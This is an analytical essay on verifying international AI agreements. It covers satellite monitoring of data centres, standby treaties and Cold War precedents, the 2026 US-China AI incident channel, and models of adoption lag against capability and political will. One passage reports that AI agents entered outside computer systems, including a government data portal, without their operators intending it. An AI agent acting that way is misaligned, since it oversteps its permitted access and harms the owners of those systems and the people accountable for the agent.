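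Companies can withhold the satellite images that analysts need. American satellite companies need a government licence to sell images, and in March 2025 Washington temporarily cut off the commercial images it had been supplying to Ukraine. Epoch AI buys its sharpest images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new buildings but are too coarse for counting cooling fans.

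Outsiders can find large data centres partly because their owners have little reason to hide them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calls the massive chillers hard to hide, which is true of commercial sites that want cheap cooling quickly. A government with something to conceal might accept the extra cost of hiding them. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, with $12 billion going to buildings, land and utilities and the rest to computing equipment. Even if concealment doubled the $12 billion, the total would rise by only about a third. A treaty limit monitored only by satellite would give a government that wanted to cheat a reason to pay that extra cost.

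## Can institutions be set up before the technology is ready?

Inspectors need an agreement to enter a rival's data centre, but governments can prepare for inspections long before they want them. Officials can write the terms, train staff and sign contracts while engineers are still working on the equipment. In a standby agreement, the parties agree on terms, procedures or bodies in advance and activate them when a stated condition occurs.

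In 2007 Britain signed advance contracts for a flu vaccine that didn't exist yet, against a virus nobody had identified. The contracts reserved factory capacity and would take effect if the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, which it did in June 2009. The first British patients got their injections in October. The contracts' weakness was that the trigger depended on how widely a virus had spread, not on how ill it made people. The 2009 flu was mild for most, and Britain ended up with far more vaccine than it needed.

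In the earlier notation, the dangerous capability arrives at D and the first harm at D + a. Let r be the time needed to finish the remaining steps after the trigger. If the trigger is the dangerous capability, and the coordinating AI already works by then, the benefit arrives at D + r, which is before the first harm if r is shorter than a. If the trigger is the first attack, the benefit arrives at D + a + r, which is too late for that attack but perhaps in time for the next.

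### Four bodies and what became of them

| Body | Agreed | Began work | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow hotline | June 1963 | August 1963 | 10 weeks |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | September 1987 | Spring 1988 | About 6 months |
| Test-ban treaty's preparatory secretariat | November 1996 | March 1997 | 4 months |
| Joint Data Exchange Center | June 2000 | Never | – |

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took about half a day to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The Soviet Union accepted the idea of a direct line the following April. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum whose annex specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the teleprinters that each side would supply. The line opened on 30 August.

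They could move so fast because the equipment was ordinary. They used teleprinters, an existing telegraph cable and an encryption machine that anyone could buy, so neither government had to reveal its own secret codes or trust the other's. Each side made the key tapes for its own messages and handed copies to the other through the embassies. Improving the line took much longer. They agreed in 1971 to add satellite links, which didn't begin working until 1978.

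Officials in Washington and Moscow use the risk reduction centres to exchange routine notices in agreed formats, for example about planned missile tests. The leaders signed the INF Treaty three months after agreeing on the centres. The treaty relied on the centres for its inspection notices, and they were already open when it took effect in June 1988. In 2013 the two governments added a link for cyber incidents. Washington reportedly first used it in October 2016, to warn Moscow about interference in the American election.

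The preparatory organisation for the test-ban treaty is the clearest case of an institution set up before its treaty was ratified. The treaty requires its verification system to be ready on the day it enters into force, so the signatories set up a secretariat in Vienna to prepare it. Signatories fund this work each year and receive the data whether or not they have ratified. The monitoring network, whose design drew on two decades of joint seismic tests, therefore kept running after the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

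The Joint Data Exchange Center would have put American and Russian officers in one room in Moscow to monitor both countries' warning data on missile launches. The idea gained support after Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack in 1995. Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the agreement in June 2000 and expected the centre to open within a year. Their governments then couldn't settle who would pay Russian taxes on the American equipment or who would be liable if something went wrong.

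Technology wasn't the obstacle to a permanent centre, since Russian officers had already spent several weeks beside American ones at an air base in Colorado at the end of 1999, in case the millennium computer bug caused false warnings. Leaders who badly wanted the centre could probably have overruled their tax and liability lawyers, so weak political will may be the deeper cause. Standby terms should still cover tax and liability, which negotiators can settle without knowing anything about the eventual technology.

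### Applying a treaty before it enters into force

Governments can also start applying a treaty before they finish ratifying it. Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Unless they have agreed otherwise, a state can stop by notifying the others that it doesn't intend to become a party. Provisional application can last for decades. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

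Syria is the most relevant example. After a nerve-gas attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, and under threat of American air strikes, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. The convention would have taken effect for Syria 30 days later, but Syria promised to apply it provisionally at once. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, about six weeks after the attack. Provisional application saved only about two weeks. They came so quickly mainly because the convention's organisation already had trained staff, equipment and laboratories.

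Provisional obligations are binding, which may make governments cautious. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it, but in 2014 arbitrators ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, partly because it had applied the treaty provisionally. Provisional application also gives officials no new powers at home. An American president could use it to start exchanging data on government computing, but not to send inspectors into private companies.

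### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China are now trying to set up an AI institution of their own. They held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led a new dialogue, which began during trade consultations in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). US officials had announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology.

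The leaders then endorsed it. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, which "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and to hold another dialogue by November. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An incident involving military AI might therefore be handled under either arrangement, and the governments would need to decide which to use.

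On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, and the US had not yet published its own account. The next day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" and Bessent described an understanding on military AI, but neither added any detail about the channel. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (roughly "US-China AI dialogue takes the stage") then reported that the two sides had set the next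 dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade talks.

Neither government appears to have announced that the AI channel is open. If it had opened as quickly as the hotline did after the 1963 memorandum was signed, it would have opened around 5 December. That is a demanding standard, because the memorandum came with a technical annex and the two governments have published only a sentence about the AI channel. The hotline took almost five months from April 1963, when Moscow accepted the idea. At that pace, the AI channel would open in mid-February 2027.

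The governments haven't said who will staff it either. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He lead the dialogue, but they won't be answering alerts overnight. Someone must be on duty with the authority to call an AI company and the technical knowledge to understand the reply. Running the preparations through the trade talks gives the project regular meetings and senior attention, but also exposes it to trade disputes. Washington tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips on 16 November, Beijing threatened countermeasures, and the trade truce expires on 10 January.

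There is also no public definition of an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche discusses a harder case, in which AI agents from one country get into sensitive infrastructure in the other. He thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents had already entered outside systems that year, including an Australian government data portal.

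That case could supply a narrow first definition: an AI agent run from one country has entered a computer system in the other without its operator intending it. The message could follow a fixed form, like notices between the risk reduction centres, and state the time, the systems affected, whether the operator has stopped the agent, and whom to call. The definition would exclude criminals' use of AI, because including it would produce far too many alerts for a crisis line. The two governments would also have to trust each other, since one that had ordered an attack could send the same message.

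### An incomplete system that can grow

A warning channel can't show whether a country is keeping to a limit on AI training. To prepare for checking this, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommended that engineers develop secure, affordable ways to check AI chips while protecting their users' secrets. It also recommended that states build an initial, incomplete verification system, with enough legal authority and precedent to close its gaps quickly once leaders wanted to.

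Baker's evidence is that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Baker found that the strongest systems had no known major failures and detected every known attempt at a serious violation.

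The weaker systems did fail, though. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the facilities that states declared, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon at undeclared sites. Governments then strengthened the rules, but more quickly where the agency already had the authority it needed. It could begin some measures in 1995 under existing agreements. Others, including wider access to undeclared sites, needed a new legal instrument, which its board approved in 1997 and each state then had to accept. This supports Baker's emphasis on flexible authority, so an AI agreement should give inspectors broader powers than their first tasks require.

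All of Baker's examples are systems that grew, so they can't show how often a weak first system stays weak. He also considered only verification, and acknowledged that talks could fail for other reasons. But he estimated that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less, which makes a small first system look affordable. The estimate assumes that the rules cover only large-scale AI development and that developers can't evade them with ordinary chips.

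For the two governments that want to declare and monitor large training runs, the preparation could look like this:

| What to prepare | Before the trigger | After the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Agree on text, liability, taxes and inspectors' rights | Sign, and apply provisionally where the law allows |
| Equipment | Test monitoring devices together and store them under joint seal | Check the seals, ship and install |
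| Approvals | Obtain both governments' permission for a named version | Confirm that the stored version is the approved one |
| Contracts and budget | Pay suppliers for an option to order more | Exercise the option |
| Staff | Clear, train and rehearse inspectors from both sides | Call them up |
| Data | Agree on log formats and have volunteer companies use them | Require the other companies to follow |

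Completing approvals and contracts in advance would probably save the most time. A new American contract can take up to two years, and an authorization to operate (ATO) can take 6 to 18 months. With both complete, the remaining steps might take a few months, mostly for shipping and installation. But even the hotline's ten weeks would be slightly too long for a cyberattack tool like ARTEX, which criminals were using within two months of its release. For biological weapons, where attackers would probably take much longer, a few months could be quick enough.

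An if-then commitment, a promise to take a specific action if a specific thing happens, can supply the trigger. For example, a government could promise, "If an agreed test shows that a model can complete a simulated attack on a power grid, we will admit inspectors to our three largest data centres within 30 days." One government can make such a promise alone, or two can make it to each other. The standby agreement then provides the inspectors, the equipment and the rights of entry. Someone both governments trust must run the test, because each government has a reason to report that its own models could not complete the attack.

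### Rules written for the wrong technology

People who write rules early have to guess what the rules will apply to. The computation threshold could become obsolete as algorithms improve, and a device approved for today's data-centre networks might not fit the next generation. An ATO usually needs renewing, so a device's approval can lapse while it is in storage. Officials may also defend a poor early design because they built it.

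This is a good argument against fixing technical details early, but it applies much less to taxes, liability, inspectors' legal status or contact numbers. Negotiators could put those in the main text and leave thresholds and devices to a technical annex, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Starting early also risks false reassurance, which an annex can't prevent. Inspections of Iraq's declared sites falsely reassured other governments to some extent, and a weak AI monitoring system could do the same unless its reports listed what it couldn't detect.

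### Paying for a body that may never be needed

An institution set up to handle a future crisis has to stay funded for years beforehand. In 2001 the Bush administration, which opposed the nuclear test-ban treaty, stopped contributing to preparations for the treaty's on-site inspections but continued to support its monitoring stations. The stations also had uses beyond the treaty. Tsunami warning centres receive their data, and the stations tracked radioactive particles around the world after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

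The cost can be compared with the expected benefit. Suppose readiness costs k a year, the trigger has a chance h of occurring each year, preparation brings the system into use m months sooner, and s is the chance that the system still fits the technology by then. If each month gained is worth L, preparation is worthwhile when

h × s × m × L > k.

Suppose, as an invented example, that preparation costs $20 million a year, the trigger has a 5% chance of occurring each year, preparation saves 18 months, and there is an even chance that the system still fits. Preparation is then worthwhile if L, the value of each month saved, is more than about $44 million. That is small compared with the damage from a serious attack on infrastructure, but L counts only the harm that monitoring prevents, so it could be close to zero if the leaders wouldn't act on the results.

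Routine work makes a budget easier to defend and keeps the staff in practice. The AI channel could carry notices of large model releases, or a monthly test message about an invented incident. Kelly and colleagues similarly argue that Washington and Beijing should get into "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. The leaders' next chance to make progress was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi were expected to meet again, according to *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*, a report on China's outreach to Congress in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

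### Tools prepared outside government

*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. People outside government may also be able to build verification software faster than states can, but officials would still have to approve it and would be unfamiliar with it when the crisis came.

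Governments might waive the usual checks, as they do in emergencies, but one government's waiver doesn't bind the other. Beijing would have particular reason to distrust an American tool that Washington had approved in a week, and Washington would feel the same about a Chinese one. Outside developers can reduce this problem by having engineers from both countries test the software early, on harmless data, and by finding an official in each government who will take responsibility for it. A half-finished tool that has those two officials' support may well be adopted sooner than a finished one that doesn't.

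## Is adoption lag the bottleneck, or is it capability or political will?

Preparing approvals and contracts in advance saves time only if slow institutions are holding up an agreement. It would achieve little if engineers couldn't build a verifier that both sides trusted, or if leaders didn't want an agreement. Good evidence supports all three explanations, and some of it fits more than one.

### The case for adoption lag

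Institutions can be slow to adopt tools that work. Fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure had signed up for Theori's flaw-finding system in 2026, although it had come third in the Pentagon's contest. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers a general theory of such delays. They call AI "normal" to mean that, like electricity and the internet, it may transform society but can remain under human control.

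Narayanan and Kapoor's theory distinguishes new methods, the products built on them, and people's early use of those products. Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, give large language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as a product, and individuals making simple apps as early adoption. People then have to adapt their work and habits, which takes longest. According to Prospect magazine, the two expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, even if the models keep improving quickly. AI that predicts sepsis often failed when hospitals tried to use it, and self-driving cars have taken longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

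A treaty verifier's mistakes could do great harm, as mistakes in a hospital can, and a government that wanted to cheat would create unusual situations on purpose.

The US-China incident channel is a good example of institutional delay, because it needs little new technology and both leaders have endorsed it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need a domestic system that requires its AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and probably assign technical staff to do it.

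The weakness of the adoption-lag explanation is that no one has yet observed two willing rivals waiting for approval to use a verifier they both trusted. Its supporters have to extrapolate from governments and companies buying software for themselves.

### Slow diffusion and a few fast attackers

Narayanan and Kapoor's stages apply to attackers too. With ARTEX, the models came first, then a developer built a product around them, and then criminals started using it. If most criminals change their habits as slowly as most hospitals do, widespread harm should also take years.

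The usual reply is that a small share of criminals can cause the harm. The strength of this reply depends on how attackers' adoption lags are distributed. Suppose the median criminal group takes ten years to use a new AI tool effectively. If every group has the same constant monthly chance of adopting it, 1% will have done so in under eight weeks. If the lags instead follow a bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of three years, the first 1% take about three years.

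ARTEX's users look like the first case, and biological weapons are probably closer to the second, so slow diffusion is much more reassuring about those weapons than about cybercrime.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. She may agree with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy proposals, but argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor also want stronger defences. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they prefer making society more resilient to restricting what companies may release, and they discuss why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. That reluctance is a form of adoption lag, and it affects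 defences that a country can adopt without other countries' consent.

### The case for capability

Adoption lag can't be the bottleneck if there is no working technology to adopt. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around today's verification hardware, and Daley calls it conjecture that monitoring could separate evidence of compliance from secrets when the adversary is a state.

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) divides cooperation between states into two stages. States first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, then enforce the one they choose, mainly by threatening to stop cooperating if the other side cheats. That threat is useless if nobody can detect cheating, so leaders who expect monitoring to fail have little reason to bargain seriously. Fearon predicts that they will discuss how to make monitoring work, sign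 a vague agreement, or not negotiate at all.

The Cold War gives this some support. The 1963 test ban covered only tests that each side could detect from its own territory. Reconnaissance satellites later made it possible to negotiate SALT I, the 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences, while the Soviet Union still refused to admit inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev had told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that inspectors would spy, whatever anyone promised.

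Fearon also points out that historians usually study negotiations that took place, and governments mostly negotiate where they think monitoring is possible, so the record of treaties makes monitoring look like a smaller obstacle than it is. This bias also affects the quick ratifications of the INF Treaty and New START, since both governments already had satellites to watch each other and, by the time of New START, two decades of experience with inspections.

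The 2026 US-China talks fit Fearon's prediction of vague agreements. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described the leaders' understanding on military AI but mentioned no way to check it. This doesn't prove that missing technology kept the promise vague, because leaders who wanted no real limits would probably have agreed to much the same thing.

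### The case for political will

Fearon thinks bargaining was a bigger obstacle to arms control in the early Cold War than verification. In the 1950s, many American officials doubted that anyone could verify an arms agreement, but they also believed the United States would be safer building more weapons. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, supported a 1955 proposal for mutual surveillance flights mainly to relieve public pressure for arms control. He wrote that year that the Soviet economy couldn't keep up with American military production forever, and that this advantage was "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". Even in the SALT I debate, after satellites had made monitoring much easier, Fearon found that the American military's objections about verification were often "acceptable cover for not liking the terms".

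President Trump has reasoned about AI in much the same way. After the September summit he said the United States led China by at least a year and "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the month's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reports. He thought China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up. Kyle Chan of Brookings called a grand bargain or arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. But he thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him freer to approve talks. A lead may therefore make it easier to set up incident channels but harder to agree on limits.

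A lack of political will can mean either of two situations, which need different remedies. At least one government may prefer no agreement to any agreement the other would accept. Alternatively, both may stand to gain from an agreement while each holds out for better terms, as in Fearon's model.

Suppose two governments can share a benefit worth 1 a year, and each has a preferred way of dividing it. Let g be the difference between a government's share under its preferred deal and its share under the other's. Let n₁ and n₂ be what each loses every year without a deal, and r the annual rate at which leaders discount the future. Waiting a little longer gives each side some chance that the other will concede, and winning would be worth g/r. In a standoff, each side's chance of conceding settles at the level where the other's expected gain from waiting just equals the cost. The average standoff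 then lasts

T = g / [r(1 + n₁ + n₂ − g)] years.

In Fearon's example, g is 1, each side loses 5 a year without a deal, and r is 10%. The average delay is one year, and the governments agree within a year about 63% of the time. If each side loses only 1 a year, the average delay rises to five years. Halving r to 5% doubles the average delay, because leaders who care more about the future expect to live with the terms for longer and so hold out longer.

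This is a pessimistic version of the model. It has other equilibria, some with shorter delays, and negotiators who can split the difference may settle sooner. Still, Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the gains from an agreement will last only a short time, so a two-year agreement on declaring AI training runs might be easier to reach than a permanent one.

Holding out also can't resolve one kind of distrust. The political scientist Tingley studied bargaining in which one side expects to become stronger and can't credibly promise not to use that strength later, so the other side may prefer conflict now. If either government expects AI to give it a decisive advantage within a few years, its promise to keep an agreement after that is hard to believe, however good the monitoring is today.

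### Does AI fit arms control at all?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further than objecting that a verifier isn't ready or that leaders don't want it. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, they call AI arms control a "category error". Arms control counts and caps weapons, they argue, but the same AI model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, or help with protein design, and an inspector's inventory would look the same in each case. They conclude that verification against an adversary is almost impossible, and that computing time, model weights and skilled engineers can't be inspected or capped.

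They also expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't have to. They think China would welcome rules that slowed the United States, because China is behind. They would instead have the United States and its allies deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud access, which they think could preserve an advantage for five to ten years.

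The point about inventories is right, and it rules out enforcing a treaty against harmful uses of general models by counting something. It is weaker against a rule on large training runs, because compliance depends on how many chips are used and for how long, not on what the model does afterwards. Dodge and Hochberg's policy also relies on governments being able to track chips. They admit that export controls can be evaded, citing a Singapore case in which prosecutors charged three men over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggled chips would weaken a treaty too, though inspectors with access to Chinese data centres could find some that export officials in Washington never would.

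The history of cheating on arms control treaties supports the political explanation more than the technical one. Other countries knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles, which limited its forces after the First World War, but lacked the will to respond. Better monitoring wouldn't have changed that. The Soviet record is harder to judge. Dodge and Hochberg call it extremely poor, whereas Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems detected every known attempt at a serious violation. Both could be right, because some of the treaties Moscow broke had little or no verification.

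Dodge and Hochberg disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section containing the category-error argument, with their editing, and that its ideas came from a conversation between one of them and the model. The argument can still be judged on its merits, but the section's factual claims are worth checking against the original sources.

If AI will never be able to verify compliance with an agreement, adoption lag is irrelevant. If verification is possible but Beijing intends to cheat, a good verifier would still be useful because it could catch the cheating, but Washington would have to be willing to act on what it found.

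### One timeline, changed one assumption at a time

A worked example can show how the three explanations interact. Suppose that in month 0 an AI model becomes good enough to break into badly maintained systems and also to find the flaws that make this possible. The other numbers are assumptions, chosen to be roughly consistent with the delays in the earlier sections:

- Attackers need 2 months to put the model to use.
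- A company needs 1 month to start using the model defensively and 2 more to patch what it finds.
- Engineers finish a verifier for large training runs in month 36.
- Both governments want an agreement on training runs from month 24.
- Approvals, contracts, ratification and installation take 18 months altogether, and can't start until the verifier works and both governments want it.

If C is the month when the verifier works, W the month when both governments become willing, and c the adoption lag, the verifier enters use in month

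max(C, W) + c = 36 + 18 = 54.

The attack comes in month 2 and the defence in month 3. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Attack | Defence | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Defenders get the model two months before attackers | 2 | 1 | 54 |
| Defence takes 1 month instead of 3 | 2 | 1 | 54 |
| Verifier works from month 0 | 2 | 3 | 42 |
| Verifier's adoption lag is 3 months | 2 | 3 | 39 |
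| Governments are willing from month 0 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Governments are unwilling until month 60 | 2 | 3 | 78 |

Only early access and faster patching put the defence before the attack, and either one is enough. The governments' willingness makes no difference because the company doesn't need it.

No single change brings the verifier into use close to the time of the first attack. Even if it works and both governments are willing from month 0, and adoption takes only 3 months, it enters use a month after the attack. With the original 18-month lag, it would enter use before the attack only if it worked and both governments were willing more than 16 months before the model arrived. A rule on training runs wouldn't stop criminals from using a model that already exists, so this comparison matters mainly for the more capable models that come later.

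The verifier can arrive first when attackers are slow. Suppose the dangerous use is a biological weapon that takes 60 months to develop, about as long as Aum Shinrikyo spent trying and failing to make one. The verifier would then be in use six months before the weapon was ready. That margin would disappear if engineers finished after month 42, adoption took more than 24 months, or governments stayed unwilling until after month 42, so capability, adoption lag or political will could each be the bottleneck.

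The formula also shows why observers may misjudge the bottleneck. Cutting a month from the adoption lag always saves a month, provided the other two conditions are eventually met, but cutting a month from the engineering saves time only if the governments would be ready before the engineers finish. In the original case, the governments could stay unwilling for another year without delaying adoption, because the engineers wouldn't have finished by then anyway, so political will would look unimportant until the verifier worked.

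These assumptions may be too generous, because they treat willingness as independent of the technology. If Fearon is right that governments don't bargain seriously until monitoring looks possible, bargaining starts in month 36. With his one-year average delay, the verifier comes into use in month 66, after the biological attack. With the five-year delay, it comes into use in month 114, and bargaining takes longer than either engineering or adoption.

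Willing leaders can shorten the adoption lag by waiving rules, adding staff or calling an early vote. Some of what looks like slow procedure is therefore weak political will, so a formula that adds the two can't cleanly separate them.

### What would count against each explanation?

The political will explanation is the hardest of the three to disprove, because its supporters can explain a quick agreement by saying that leaders wanted it and a slow one by saying that they didn't. Testing it requires signs of willingness that appear before the outcome and involve some sacrifice, such as paying for joint tests, opening a sensitive site, or losing political support over an unpopular vote.

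If two governments had done these things, and a monitoring device had survived attacks by both sides' best hackers but still waited three years for approval, that would be strong evidence that the bottleneck was adoption lag rather than capability or political will. An outright refusal would be harder to interpret, because the governments might still fear that the device leaked secrets, in which case it wasn't ready for use in a treaty.

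If Washington and Beijing approved a shared verifier within weeks during a crisis, that would be evidence against adoption lag as an independent obstacle, because it would show that approval can be quick once leaders care. Syria in 2013 is only a partial precedent, because the chemical weapons inspectors who arrived within weeks worked for an existing organisation. A crisis in which governments had to approve something unfamiliar would be a fairer test.

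The capability explanation would be weaker if governments had a good enough tool and ignored it. This is arguably already the case for part of the job. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start counting chips in declared data centres now, yet neither government is known to have asked the other for this. Defenders of the capability explanation can reply that a count isn't worth the exposure because it doesn't reveal hidden sites or what the chips are doing. The explanation would be harder to defend if engineers solved those problems too and the talks still didn't become more serious.

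Changes in the American lead would also be informative. If Washington is holding out because it is ahead, as Dulles did, its interest in limits should grow as the lead shrinks, even if verification hasn't improved. Chan's view suggests a shrinking lead might instead make Trump less willing to talk at all. If the lead stayed the same and verification improved, the capability explanation would predict serious bargaining soon after, as happened with satellites and SALT I, while the other two would predict little change.
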